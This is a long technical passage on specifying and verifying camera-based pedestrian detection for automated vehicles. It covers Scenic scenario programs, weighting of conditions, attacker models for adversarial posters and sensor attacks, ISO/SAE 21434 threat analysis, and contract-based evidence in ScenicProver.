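Every test has some mix of conditions, even a road trial in which nobody records it, and a scenario program at least lets a reviewer see the mix and object. This is a reason to include probabilities in a requirement, even though nobody knows the true distribution and a critic could call them guesses. But an approximation of the real distribution can be worse than none, although Wiesbrock argues otherwise. In the example with darkness, a test based on a model that assumes independence could pass a detector that ought to fail, whereas a team with no model could test dark, rainy scenes separately and find that the detector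 misses a fifth of the pedestrians.

One reply to the critic is that testers can reweight old results when they get better figures. The tester assigns each old run to a class, then multiplies the run's weight by the class's new probability divided by the class's share of the old runs. Changing heavy rain from 35% to 50% in this way gives the 97.95% above without new simulations. Reweighting reduces precision, however, and Wiesbrock warns that testers must recalculate the significance of their results. By a standard approximation, 1,000 runs with 35% heavy rain are about as precise as 910 ordinary runs after reweighting to 50%, and only about as precise as 430 after reweighting to 90%.

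Reweighting also requires that the failure rate be roughly the same throughout each class, which Wiesbrock admits is hardly possible to ensure, and that the old tests include every class that matters. Line 13 removes all pedestrians more than 30 metres away when r exceeds two thirds, so reweighting those runs cannot show how the detector performs on pedestrians at that distance for those values of r.

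Reporting results separately for each condition avoids having to weight the conditions. Wiesbrock gives a strong reason to do so, using the example of a railway system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people were equally common, a system that missed light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million would average almost exactly the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately. Requirement P-1 already does this for its four combinations of rain and distance, but each combination needs a full set of runs. Separate results also don't give the overall failure rate, which a manufacturer needs to estimate how many pedestrians its cars will miss.

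The third reply is to require the detector to meet the threshold under every distribution in a family. Let h be the share of scenes with heavy rain. The detector's success rate is 99.9% − 3.9% × h, so if the requirement covers every h from 20% to 60%, the tester only has to check the upper end, where the rate is 97.56% and the detector fails the requirement. With more factors, the family can also include different strengths of dependence, such as those in the table on darkness and rain. If the family includes every mix of the chosen conditions, the requirement on the average success rate becomes a requirement on the rate in each condition.

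Using a family of distributions requires no extra simulations if the tester already has precise results for each condition, but it does require a better detector. With 99.9% success outside heavy rain, a detector needs 94.5% success in heavy rain to meet the threshold if the heavy-rain share is 35%, and 96.7% if the share is 60%. Someone also has to justify the two ends of the family. Rainfall and traffic records can support a range such as 20% to 60% much better than a single figure such as 35%, so an overall rate should normally come with a family, alongside separate thresholds for the known hazards.

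## Stating what an attacker may do

Requirement P-1 does not cover anyone who wants the camera to fail. Scenic draws the rain, the distance and the pedestrian's appearance at random. Suppose the manufacturer also wants the camera to keep working near a poster put up to confuse it. An engineer could draw the poster's position at random too, from `Range(0, 50)`, in metres along the kerb. If the detector misses the pedestrian only when the poster is in one particular half-metre, that happens in 1% of runs, so the detector scores 99% and meets a 98% threshold. But an attacker who has found that half-metre will put the poster there every time, and the detector will score zero.

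A frequency describes weather fairly because weather does not depend on where the detector is weak. Better data would not supply a comparable frequency for the attacker's poster. Ordinary posters come from advertisers who have never thought about the detector, and the people behind past attacks will try something else once the detector changes.

Vehicle standards already assess accidents and attacks differently. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, rates how often a vehicle is exposed to a dangerous situation. The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, rates how feasible an attack is. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied both to perception networks in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. One of their hazards is a network that fails to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions. The matching threat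 is an attacker who puts an object unfamiliar to the network in front of the car. They rated the feasibility of this attack as only medium because such inputs are rare. Rare inputs can be expected to cause few accidents, but their rarity hardly hinders an attacker, who needs only one such object.

### What the attacker knows when choosing

In this invented case, the road is equally likely to be dry or wet, and an attacker can put an object in one of three places.

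| Placement | Dry road | Wet road | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | Passes | 50% |
| B | Passes | Fails | 50% |
| C | Passes | Passes | 100% |

Let w be the random conditions, here the state of the road, and let a be the attacker's choice from a permitted set. Let s(w, a) be the probability that a run with those values meets the specification. E means an average, and min means the lowest value over the permitted choices.

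If the attacker acts at random and uses each placement equally often, the requirement is

E_a E_w [s(w, a)] ≥ p.

The left side is the average of 50%, 50% and 100%, or 67%.

An attacker who has to fix a choice before the conditions are known will look for the placement with the lowest average:

min_a E_w [s(w, a)] ≥ p.

A and B are equally good for this attacker, and the pass rate is 50%.

An attacker who sees the conditions first can use A on a dry road and B on a wet one:

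E_w [min_a s(w, a)] ≥ p.

The pass rate is now 0%, with the same detector and the same three placements.

The pass rate never rises from one formula to the next, because the best fixed choice does at least as much damage as a random one, and an attacker who sees the conditions can still use that fixed choice. The last two formulas can give very different pass rates. For example, there might be 100 equally likely conditions and 100 placements, where each placement causes a failure in a different condition. The pass rate is then 99% if the attacker picks a placement at random or fixes one in advance, but zero if the attacker sees the conditions first. A requirement that the detector work "for any placement of the object" could mean either of the last two formulas.

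The right formula depends on the attack. An attacker who paints a mark on the road has to leave it there whatever the weather, but one who uses a folding sign can check the weather before putting it out.

An attacker who can wait for particular weather has nearly as much control as one who can choose it. Suppose the attacker can use only placement A, and puts the object out when the road is dry and removes it when the road is wet. The pass rate is 50% over all runs, because every run on a wet road passes, but zero over the runs with the object in place, so the requirement has to specify which runs count.

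The requirement also has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets. A detector that passes 98% of runs under attack has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts, and 100 cars can pass a poster beside a busy road in a few minutes. A pass-rate threshold that is acceptable for rain may therefore be far too low for an attacker who needs to cause only one crash.

### External parameters in Scenic

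A Scenic program can use external parameters, whose values come from an outside tool, to separate what is chosen from what is left to chance. The fragment below restates the invented case.

```
1  param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
2  surface = Uniform('dry', 'wet')
3  place = VerifaiOptions(['A', 'B', 'C'])
```

Scenic draws the road surface in line 2, while VerifAI, the search tool, supplies the placement in line 3. According to Scenic's current documentation, the outside tool sets every external parameter before Scenic draws any other value. The built-in mechanism therefore fits an attacker who chooses before knowing the conditions.

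The sampler, the method that picks the values, determines how hard that attacker tries. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists two passive samplers, random and Halton, and three active ones, which use cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. Scenic's default is the Halton sampler, which spreads its values evenly and would try the three placements about equally often, for a pass rate of about 67%. An engineer who marked a value as external and kept the default sampler would therefore be testing against an attacker who acts at random.

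Line 1 selects the cross-entropy sampler instead. If the tester returns a score after each run, the sampler shifts towards values that have given low scores. Here it should learn to avoid C and bring the pass rate down to about 50%. It could not reach 0%, because it chooses a placement before Scenic draws the road surface.

The tester has to write a custom sampler to represent an attacker who sees the conditions before acting. Scenic calls the method `sampleGiven` for each external parameter after drawing any values the parameter depends on, and the custom sampler can choose the parameter's value at that point. VerifAI's own parameters use this method only to look up the value they received earlier.

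A reviewer cannot tell from line 3 alone that an attacker chooses the placement, because engineers also use external parameters to evenly cover a range of values for ordinary quantities such as rain. The requirement therefore has to state which parameters the attacker chooses and what the attacker knows when choosing each one.

#### A rule that lets the attacker choose the weather

Suppose the object in placement A would wash away in the wet, so an engineer adds a `require` statement that rules out A on a wet road. After a rejection, Scenic gets new values from the outside tool and then redraws everything else. If the attacker always chooses A, Scenic discards every wet scene and keeps every dry one. The attacker therefore always gets a dry road, and the pass rate for A falls from 50% to 0%.

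The engineer can avoid this by keeping the wet scenes and moving the washed-away object out of sight. The detector passes those runs, and the rate stays at 50%. A reviewer should look closely at any `require` statement that contains both an attacker-chosen value and a random one.

Rejections can also mislead the search. When Scenic rejects a scene, there is no test result, so the sampler receives a preset score. According to a comment in Scenic's source code, the default score stops the cross-entropy sampler from learning from the rejection. For the other active samplers, the tester has to set a suitable score by hand.

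#### Testing every placement

With only a few placements, the tester can run every placement under each draw of the conditions instead of searching. The results form a table with one row per draw and one column per placement. The average of the whole table is the pass rate against an attacker who acts at random. The lowest column average is the rate against an attacker who fixes a placement, and the share of rows without a failure is the rate against one who sees the conditions. The rows are independent, so the tester can calculate confidence bounds as in P-1, treating each row as one trial. With 20 placements and the 4,000 draws in P-1, this method takes 80,000 simulations, or about three months on one machine at 100 seconds each.

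If the poster can stand anywhere along the kerb, nobody can test every position, so a search can refute the requirement but not confirm it. The tester should rerun the worst position found with newly sampled conditions, because it may have looked worst partly by chance.

### What a threat assumption has to declare

The table sets out an invented threat assumption, P-2, which adds a poster to the pedestrian example. All the values are placeholders.

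| Item | Value in P-2 | Can Scenic express it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may place or alter | One flat, upright poster | Yes |
| Size | At most 1.2 by 1.8 metres | Yes |
| Location | Along 50 metres of kerb, without covering any of the pedestrian in the camera's view | Mostly |
| Surface pattern | One of 20 images in a frozen list | As a choice from the list; not as "any printable pattern" |
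| What the attacker sees first | The rain, but not where the pedestrian will stand | With a custom sampler |
| Access | The pavement; not the car, its software or its training data | Only by leaving everything else unchanged |
| Knowledge of the system | Can watch an identical car brake, but cannot read its network | No |
| Number of attempts | 500 trials beforehand, then one poster | No |
| Time | One week to prepare; the poster stays up for 30 days | No |

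Scenic 3 handles the first two rows well with its three-dimensional shapes, but the location is harder to define. Without the rule about covering the pedestrian, an attacker could stand the poster in front of them, which would not test the detector. An engineer might try to prevent this with `require ego can see ped`, but Scenic counts a pedestrian as visible if a single ray reaches an elbow. This would rarely matter with random positions, but a search for failures would concentrate on positions where only the elbow shows, and the detector would fail for a reason the engineer never meant to test. The program needs a stricter geometric rule, such as a minimum gap between the poster and the pedestrian as the camera sees them.

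Scenic expresses the surface pattern less well than the other rows it can partly express. An attacker may optimise a poster's image against the detector, and there are far too many possible images to describe with a few ranges. If the simulator interface supports it, the program can choose from a list of image files. A separate tool has to produce those files, and the requirement should specify how. Otherwise, a supplier could fill the list with 20 harmless advertisements.

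Much of an attacker's capability does not appear in the scene. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes that the attacker has already broken into the vehicle's systems, knows the perception network's structure, parameters and training procedure, and tries not to be detected by monitoring software, operators or bystanders. An arrangement of roads and pedestrians cannot express these assumptions, so they need to be written in a document that accompanies the program.

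Knowledge, attempts and time still affect the test, because the tester's search stands in for the attacker. If P-2 allows 500 trials beforehand and the tester's search makes only 50, the detector is tested against a weaker attacker than the requirement describes. If the assumption gives the attacker full knowledge of the network, the search should use that knowledge too. The requirement should therefore fix the search method and its budget, along with the items already frozen in P-1.

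### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

A manufacturer that follows ISO/SAE 21434 will already have written down part of what an attacker may do, because the standard requires a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through the steps for a headlamp that switches automatically between high and low beam.

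The analysts first define the system and its surroundings, then list the assets that need protection, such as the signal that turns the lamp on. For each asset, they describe a damage scenario, here a collision after the lamp goes out at night, and rate its impact from negligible to severe. They then describe a threat scenario that could cause the damage, here a forged "off" signal, and the attack paths that lead to it. They rate the feasibility of each path and use a matrix to combine that rating with the impact. The forged signal has a severe impact and medium feasibility, which gives a risk of 4 out of 5. A second attack, which leaves the lamp stuck on low beam, has a moderate impact and low feasibility, which gives a risk of 2.

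Analysts can base an attack's feasibility on five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. These factors are a useful checklist for a threat assumption, and P-2 has a rough counterpart for each except expertise. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives the feasibility scale, on which "high" means that the attack takes little effort and "very low" means that it takes a great deal.

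A feasibility rating therefore measures effort, and an engineer should not turn it into a probability. If an analyst rates the poster attack "low", it would be a mistake to include the poster in 5% of the program's scenes. The rating should help decide whether the requirement covers the attack. If the requirement does cover it, the detector has to meet the threshold with the poster present.

The ratings need review because the standard does not prescribe a rating method. Marques and colleagues tried their own method, based on a public catalogue of attack patterns, and got a risk of 3 for the forged signal, compared with 4 in the standard's example. For the second attack they got 2, the same as in the example. As they describe it, the method adds points for an attack's likelihood and for the skill it requires, so an attack that needs more skill counts as more feasible. This seems backwards.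 Reversing the skill points would raise the second attack's risk from 2 to 3.

### From a threat to a test

*From TARA to Test* (Marksteiner, Schmittner and colleagues, 2023) describes a partly automated way to turn a threat analysis into tests. It cites UN Regulation R155, which requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life and to verify their measures by testing. A threat-modelling tool found 103 threats in the researchers' model of a car. It arranged related threats in an attack tree, whose branches lead from an entry point, such as the infotainment system, to a goal, such as a false reading on the speedometer. The researchers then labelled each step along a branch with an action, and the sequence of labels became a test scenario.

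They also give each path a cost, and call a system sufficiently secure if every path's cost is at least a chosen threshold. A perception requirement could use this idea. If c(a) is the effort choice a requires and B is the most effort the requirement covers, the permitted set is every a with c(a) ≤ B. Someone would still have to estimate the effort behind each poster. Marksteiner and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they rate the strength of defences. A rating that refers to a particular technology may become outdated, while one based on the attacker's expertise, equipment and time lasts longer but is more subjective.

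The actions in their scenarios come from ALIA, an attack language for automotive testing that Wolschke, Marksteiner and colleagues (2021) designed in *An Agnostic Domain Specific Language for Implementing Attacks*. An ALIA script lists actions with optional preconditions and postconditions, and a separate database holds the details of each vehicle. If a precondition does not hold, the software skips that action and continues with the rest, so the tester can find out whether only one defence would have stopped the attack or several. In the team's demonstration, the speed and engine-speed gauges moved while the car stood still. ALIA suits attacks on a vehicle's internal networks and does not represent roads, weather or pedestrians. But its preconditions are useful to a reviewer because they list what has to be true before each step can work.

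ADSecLang, presented in Roberts's *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (2025), comes closer to describing attacks on perception. It divides a test into three files, which describe the environment (town, weather and traffic), the vehicle and its sensors, and the attack. The attack file has entries for the method, the attacker's tools, knowledge and capability, the sensor affected, and the change in its data. Roberts contrasts this with an earlier Scenic program about a malicious lead vehicle in a convoy. That program showed the effect of a successful attack but left out the technical method.

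Roberts tested two attacks on a driving system with a single camera in CARLA. In the first, the attack file tripled the brightness of the camera image to imitate a strong light. The car left its lane and completed only 8% of the route. In the second, a simulated laser beam made the car run a red light, and it completed 71% of the route. A continuous search for the best beam was too slow to run during the drive, so Roberts prepared the pattern beforehand. The second test therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who could adapt the beam to each new view.

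The attack file is easy to review, but only part of it affects the test. In the brightness example, the code uses only the attack's name and the 300% figure. The file also describes the attacker's knowledge, tool and ability to aim the light, but the code does not use these descriptions, so changing them would not change the run. The light has no position on the road, because the program brightens every pixel by the same factor. For a requirement, it seems best to combine the two approaches, using Scenic to place physical objects in the scene and a separate attack file to record the assumptions about access, knowledge and effort.

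Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, show how much naming an attack leaves unspecified. They note that ISO/SAE 21434 does not cover specific attacks, so they started from a safety analysis of a car with automatic emergency braking. The analysis produced 15 hazard scenarios, such as brakes not working because a sensor has failed. They collected published attacks on radar, cameras and laser scanners, sorted them into 11 types and linked them to the hazards, which gave 102 attack scenarios.

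In one of these attack scenarios, a camera misses a pedestrian because of an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that disrupts object detection. The description omits the patch's position and the car's speed. Shimizu and colleagues can fill in such details only after they embed the attack in a driving scenario. Their simulator supports 278 driving scenarios, counting variations, so combining each one with every attack would give 28,356 cases, even without varying the attacker's position.

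In their worked example, a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles while an attacker jams the car's radar. The researchers varied the attacker's position and signal strength over a grid and marked each combination "safe" or "crash". With the radar alone, crashes were more likely when the signal was stronger or the attacker was closer. At one setting where the radar detected the pedestrian too late, adding the camera let the car stop in time. The grid lets a reviewer see which of the attacker's choices cause a crash, but only for one driving situation at one speed.

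The team also compared two rules for confirming that a detected object is real. A rule that needed two detections in two attempts led to fewer crashes under jamming than one that needed nine in 12, but it sometimes made the vehicle brake too early. A requirement that counted only crashes would favour the first rule, so P-2 should keep P-1's limit on false alarms.

### The risk of writing the limits down

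Anyone who reads a written attacker model can see which attacks it leaves out. If P-2 covers posters up to 1.2 metres wide, the supplier has little reason to train the detector on wider ones, and an attacker who has read the requirement knows to print one 1.3 metres wide. Pavlitska and colleagues include attackers who deliberately present data unlike anything in the training set, and no list of permitted attacks can anticipate everything such attackers might do.

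But an unwritten attacker model also has limits, and nobody can review them. If a requirement mentions only "malicious attacks", as the true-or-false factor in Shahbeigi and colleagues' table does, a tester still has to choose which posters to use and where to put them. A supplier could meet the requirement by testing against one faded sticker. A security specialist can read the limits in P-2 and object that 20 images are too few, or that an attacker could buy the car and copy its network.

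The case for writing the limits down is stronger, because an attacker can exceed them whether or not they are written. Leaving them unwritten at most keeps some details secret, and a manufacturer can do that by restricting who may read the written limits. The reviewer can also withhold the 20 images until the supplier has delivered the detector, as with the random seed in P-1.

The objection is partly right, because passing P-2 is not evidence about wider posters. The tester can find out how much this matters by testing some. Suppose the detector passes 99% of runs with posters 1.2 metres wide. If it still passes 97% at 1.5 metres, the exact limit makes little difference. If it passes only 40%, the manufacturer needs a good reason to stop at 1.2 metres. The width of a bus shelter's poster frame would not be a good enough reason, because an attacker doesn't have to use the frame.

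## Dividing the requirement into conditions and combining the evidence

Testing a requirement such as P-1 as a whole is slow, and one change to the car can make the results useless. At the speed Ito and Azumi measured, the 4,000 runs in P-1 would take one machine five to seven days. Repeating each run with a poster in 20 different places would take 20 times as long. If the supplier then retrains the network, the tester has to start again, because nobody knows which of the old results still hold.

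A single block also uses simulation time on easy scenes that could go to hard ones, and the average can hide a dangerous condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) studies TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of the taxiway. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The researchers combined TaxiNet's error rates with a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the chance of the aircraft straying too far from the centreline in 40 time steps.

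| Light in steps 1 to 20 | Light in steps 21 to 40 | Chance of straying too far |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

These are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing along it. A tester who saw only the pooled figure would overestimate the risk in good light tenfold and underestimate the risk in the dark by nearly half.

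### Contracts

An engineer can keep conditions apart by writing contracts. A contract pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G, and a trace satisfies it if

A ⇒ G,

which means that the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. A trace that breaks the assumption satisfies the contract whatever else happens, so a contract for light rain demands nothing in heavy rain. The four regions in P-1 would become four contracts with the same guarantee, specification S. If the supplier had a proof for one region, the tester could spend the simulation time on the other three.

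Contracts can cover separate parts of the car as well as separate conditions. One contract might require the perception software to measure the distance to an obstacle to an accuracy of 10 centimetres, and another might require the control software to brake when that distance is too short.

### Evidence in ScenicProver

The ScenicProver framework, by Vin and colleagues, keeps track of such contracts and calculates what they guarantee together. The engineer supplies a Scenic program as the model of the environment, then describes the car as a set of components and declares each one's inputs and outputs. A component can contain readable code or a neural network that the software treats as a black box.

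The contracts use temporal logic and can refer to anything in the Scenic scene. For example, `always self.speed <= (next self.speed)` means that an object never slows down. Each contract needs one of three kinds of evidence:

- Tests: ScenicProver simulates runs and calculates the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share that satisfy the contract.
- A proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step: ScenicProver generates the statement to prove from the contract and the component's code, and an accepted proof counts as 100%. It can translate only simple code without loops, which in practice rules out a neural network.
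- A declared assumption: the engineer enters a probability and a confidence level, perhaps from a manufacturer's specifications, and ScenicProver takes them as given.

Vin and colleagues tried this on a simplified emergency-braking system, which must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. A radar, a laser sensor and a camera each measure the gap, and the software uses the middle reading.

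| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | The car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Distance correct within 0.1 m | Declared |
| Laser sensor | No rain or snow | Distance correct within 0.1 m | Declared |
| Perception as a whole | A narrower car, or rain or snow | Distance correct within 0.1 m | Tests |
| Speedometer | None | Speed exactly right | Declared |
| Safety filter in the control software | None | Full braking when the measured distance is too short | Lean proof |
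| Brakes | None | Full braking cuts the speed by a set amount at each step | Declared, at 99% |

When the car ahead is wide and the weather is clear, the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance. The middle of the three readings must then be accurate too, however wrong the camera is, because it cannot be above both accurate readings or below both. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove the perception contract for these conditions without simulating them.

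ScenicProver still has to show that the separate contracts together imply the one the regulator wants. A tool called Pacti computes many of the combinations automatically. When Pacti cannot show that the combined contract implies the desired one, the engineer has to supply a Lean proof. Vin and colleagues did this for the final step, which derives a safe gap from accurate distances and working brakes.

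### Adding up the chances of failure

To keep its distance, the car needs its perception and its brakes to work in the same run. Suppose perception satisfies its contract with probability at least p₁, and the brakes satisfy theirs with probability at least p₂. Perception then fails in at most a share 1 − p₁ of runs, and the brakes in at most 1 − p₂. The share of runs with at least one failure is largest when the two never fail together, and even then it is no more than the sum of these limits. Therefore

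P(both hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

In one version of the study, Vin and colleagues tested perception in all conditions and got a lower bound of 92.55%. With the 99% they assumed for the brakes, the bound for the car was

92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%.

Multiplying the two figures would give 91.62%, but that is valid only if the failures are independent or tend to coincide. The addition rule is valid however the failures are related, but its guarantee weakens with many components. For ten contracts at 99% each, it guarantees only 90% overall.

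ScenicProver also combines the confidence levels, multiplying 99.9% by 99.9% to get 99.8%, which assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. The assumption makes little difference here, because even without it the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 0.1% + 0.1%, which again leaves 99.8%.

More importantly, both bounds must refer to the same distribution of traces. Vin and colleagues argue that after a change, engineers need to retest only the components that changed. This is right for proofs, which cover every trace, but test results are harder to reuse. If new brakes slow the car less sharply, the camera approaches the pedestrian differently, and the old perception tests no longer come from the right distribution.

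### The weak merge

The perception contract for all conditions combines a proof for wide cars in clear weather with tests for everything else. Vin and colleagues introduced an operation for this, the weak merge. It combines two contracts into one that assumes A₁ or A₂ and guarantees G₁ or G₂. Here the two guarantees are the same, so the merged contract's guarantee is just as strong. If one contract allowed an error of 0.1 metres and the other 0.5 metres, the merged contract would guarantee only an error of at most 0.5 metres.

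When the two assumptions are complementary, every trace meets exactly one of them, and the bounds combine as a weighted average:

p = p₁ · P(A₁) + p₂ · (1 − P(A₁)).

In the braking study, p₁ is 100% because of the proof, p₂ is 93.34% from the tests, and the sensor guarantees cover about 35% of the space. The formula gives roughly 95.7%.

ScenicProver counts passes among sampled scenes, so it does not require P(A₁) in advance. It draws each scene from the program and checks the width of the car ahead and the weather. If the proof covers them, the scene counts as a pass without simulation. ScenicProver simulates all the other scenes. This method produced 5,322 passes out of 5,519 scenes and a lower bound of 95.59%.

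The program sets the weights, so the average is valid only when nobody chooses the conditions. If an attacker waits for rain, the car is outside the conditions that the proof covers, and the bound for perception is then 93.34% at best.

### Results for the car and the drone

With the brakes included, the merged contract gives a bound of 94.59% for the whole car after eight hours of simulation, compared with 91.55% for testing in all conditions. Vin and colleagues report that the version with sensor guarantees needed 15 minutes to exceed the other version's eight-hour result. They present 91.55% as the result of testing the system as a whole, although it also relies on the assumed brakes and the proof about the safety filter.

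The improvement depends on the declared sensor guarantees, and the logs give some reason to doubt them. Both versions estimate how often perception satisfies the same contract under the same program. If the true rate were 95.59%, the 3,594 runs across all conditions should have included about 158 failures. They included 220, far too many to be explained by chance. One explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes exceeded the permitted error even with a wide car in clear weather. A failure rate of around 7% in those conditions, which the merged contract treats as zero, would fit the figures. There may be another cause, but 100 simulations in those conditions would be enough to check, because a 7% failure rate would almost certainly produce at least one failure.

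The drone study has no such discrepancy. The drone flies along a corridor and must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor. It has two positioning systems, one using satellites and the other a camera and motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assumed that both are accurate to within 0.3 metres when reception is good and the wind is moderate. Together with limits on the wind for the drone's controls, these conditions covered 53% of the space.

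In eight hours, whole-system testing completed 1,752 drone runs, for a lower bound of 99.61%. The version with contracts simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes because of the proof, which raised the bound to 99.81%. No run failed in either version, so the improvement comes entirely from the larger number of passes counted. Whole-system testing would have needed about 17 hours to reach the same bound. The controller aims to stay 3.2 metres from the wall and floor, and poor reception shifts the satellite position by at most 1.5 metres, which may explain why even the difficult runs passed.

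Proofs have also become much faster to write. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the braking proofs by hand, while the AI programming tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks both in the same way, so a reviewer can concentrate on whether the contracts are the right ones.

### Reusing runs on different roads

A tester can also divide a long drive into segments. Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, did this for a car that follows another through a junction and must stay 5 to 15 metres behind it. They simulated the approach, recorded where the cars ended up, and used those states as starting points for separate simulations of the left turn, the right turn and the road straight ahead. Simulating the segments took a little over two hours, while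 simulating complete drives took six to eight.

Their method requires a specification that a tester can check at each moment without knowing what happened earlier, but many specifications depend on earlier events. For example, if a car may nearly stop only once, a car that nearly stops once on each of two segments passes both separately but fails the drive as a whole. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by carrying a record of the specification's progress from one segment to the next.

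They also simulate each type of segment separately, from its own distribution of starting states, and reuse the traces in any drive that contains it. A car may enter a junction differently after a straight road than it did in the separate simulations, so they give each junction trace the weight

(how likely its starting state is at the end of the previous segment) / (how likely it was in the separate simulations).

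For example, suppose 10% of the separate junction traces start fast, but 40% of cars leave the straight road fast. The fast traces get a weight of 40/10, or 4, and the others get 60/90, or about 0.67. The researchers estimate the two likelihoods by smoothing the recorded states into a continuous distribution.

The test used four types of segment: a straight road, a curve, a junction and a roundabout. Pomalapally and colleagues generated 1,000 traces for each type and combined them to estimate results for seven composite drives. They checked four specifications on each drive and compared the estimates with the results of 1,000 complete simulations per drive. The 28 pairs of figures differed by 3.9 percentage points on average, and eight pairs differed by more than 5 points.

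The largest gap was for a drive with a straight road followed by a curve, a junction and a roundabout in random order. The specification required the car to hold a large steering angle for three consecutive steps at some point. In complete simulations, 31.0% of drives met it, but the combined estimate was 42.6%, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the states in which cars left one segment and the states in which the separate traces of the next segment began. Weights can correct the proportions of starting states, but they cannot supply missing ones, for example when cars leave the curve at an angle from which no junction trace starts. They recommend varying the starting speeds and headings in the separate simulations so that the two sets of states overlap.

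An average difference of about 4 points is tolerable in early development, where the researchers expect the method to be most useful, but it is too large for a requirement with a 98% threshold. Some of the difference is chance, since a rate near 50% estimated from 1,000 runs can easily be off by 3 points. But the errors also tend to overstate safety, which is dangerous. For the two safety specifications on drives with a fixed order of segments, the combined estimate was higher than the result of complete simulation in nine out of ten cases. Because the method produces estimates rather than lower bounds, its results cannot be used in the p₁ + p₂ − 1 rule.

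The method saves simulation time only when the same traces are used for several drives. When Pomalapally and colleagues gave both methods the same simulation time for each drive, the methods' average errors were almost equal.

Watson and colleagues use a stricter way to connect segments. For each one, they state a condition on the distribution of starting states, a condition on the distribution of end states, and an upper limit ε on the chance of an error. Two segments can follow each other only if the end condition of the first implies the start condition of the second. The chance of an error over both is then at most

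1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂).

If every segment starts and ends under the same condition and has the same limit ε, k segments in any order have an error chance of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 2%, ten segments give a limit of about 18%. The limit is often much higher than the true error chance, but a mismatch between segments prevents the calculation, whereas weighting still produces a number despite the mismatch. The limit depends on a simplified model with a finite number of states, whose perception error rates come from a set of test images.

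### Reading an assurance case

ScenicProver can print its results as an assurance case, an indented tree that leads from the overall bound down to each test, proof and declared assumption. The tree for the braking study lists what the 94.59% figure depends on, starting with the assumption that neither car ever exceeds 5.4 metres per second (about 19 km/h). A trace in which a car goes faster satisfies the contract even if it ends in a crash. The test scenes come from a file called `highway.scenic`, and highway traffic is usually faster than this, so a reviewer should ask how many of the traces stay within the limit.

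Further down, the contract for the brakes contains no assumption about the weather, so the 99% has to hold in every kind of weather the program can produce. Someone who knows how cars brake on snow might object. The laser's guarantee applies when `weather` is 0 or 1, but the tree doesn't explain these codes, so the reviewer also has to read the program. The tree identifies the program by file name and checksum but does not list the simulator version, which P-1 would also freeze.

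A reviewer can raise all these objections without running a simulation. Some concern declared assumptions, but the program is also an assumption. If an engineer changed its distributions so that the proof covered half as many scenes, the bound would fall from 94.59% to about 93.5%, even though the car had not changed. Such a bound is also sound only for the simulated car. A manufacturer that publishes the figure should also publish the program and the list of assumptions, because the figure means little without them.

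An assumption that was correct when a regulator approved the car may be wrong in another city. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore propose adding a second probability to the guarantee. They first use recorded runs to set a range for the probability of each perception error, and then calculate the lowest safety rate possible within those ranges. In a new environment, they collect more runs and estimate the chance that its error probabilities also fall within the ranges. For example, there might be a 90% chance that the old model fits the new city and that the car is therefore safe in at least 99% of runs there. They have tried this only on a synthetic route-following task and on a simulated car climbing a hill. Widening the ranges raises the chance that the model fits the new city but lowers the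 guaranteed safety rate, because wider ranges allow for worse perception.

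## Reviewing a program before tests are run

If the program for the pedestrian example never produces a low sun, no result from P-1 will show how the camera performs in glare. A reviewer can find many such omissions in a day or two, before anyone runs a week of simulations. The reviewer first reads the written operating conditions, then examines the scenes the program generates and compares them with goals that somebody else has written. Finally, the reviewer checks how the program was written, since its author may be a language model.

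### Tracing each operating condition to the code

The ODD is a better place to start a review than the program, which contains only what its author remembered to include. ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) provides headings for ODDs, mainly for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. The headings fall into three groups: scenery, such as lanes, junctions and road surfaces; environmental conditions, such as weather, particulates and illumination; and dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself.

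For each attribute in the ODD, the reviewer looks for a line of code that varies it, a fixed value that somebody chose, or a written exclusion. The table shows the results for P-1, assuming that the ODD is town roads by day in dry or rainy weather, and that the code converting r into weather changes only the rain and leaves the sun high.

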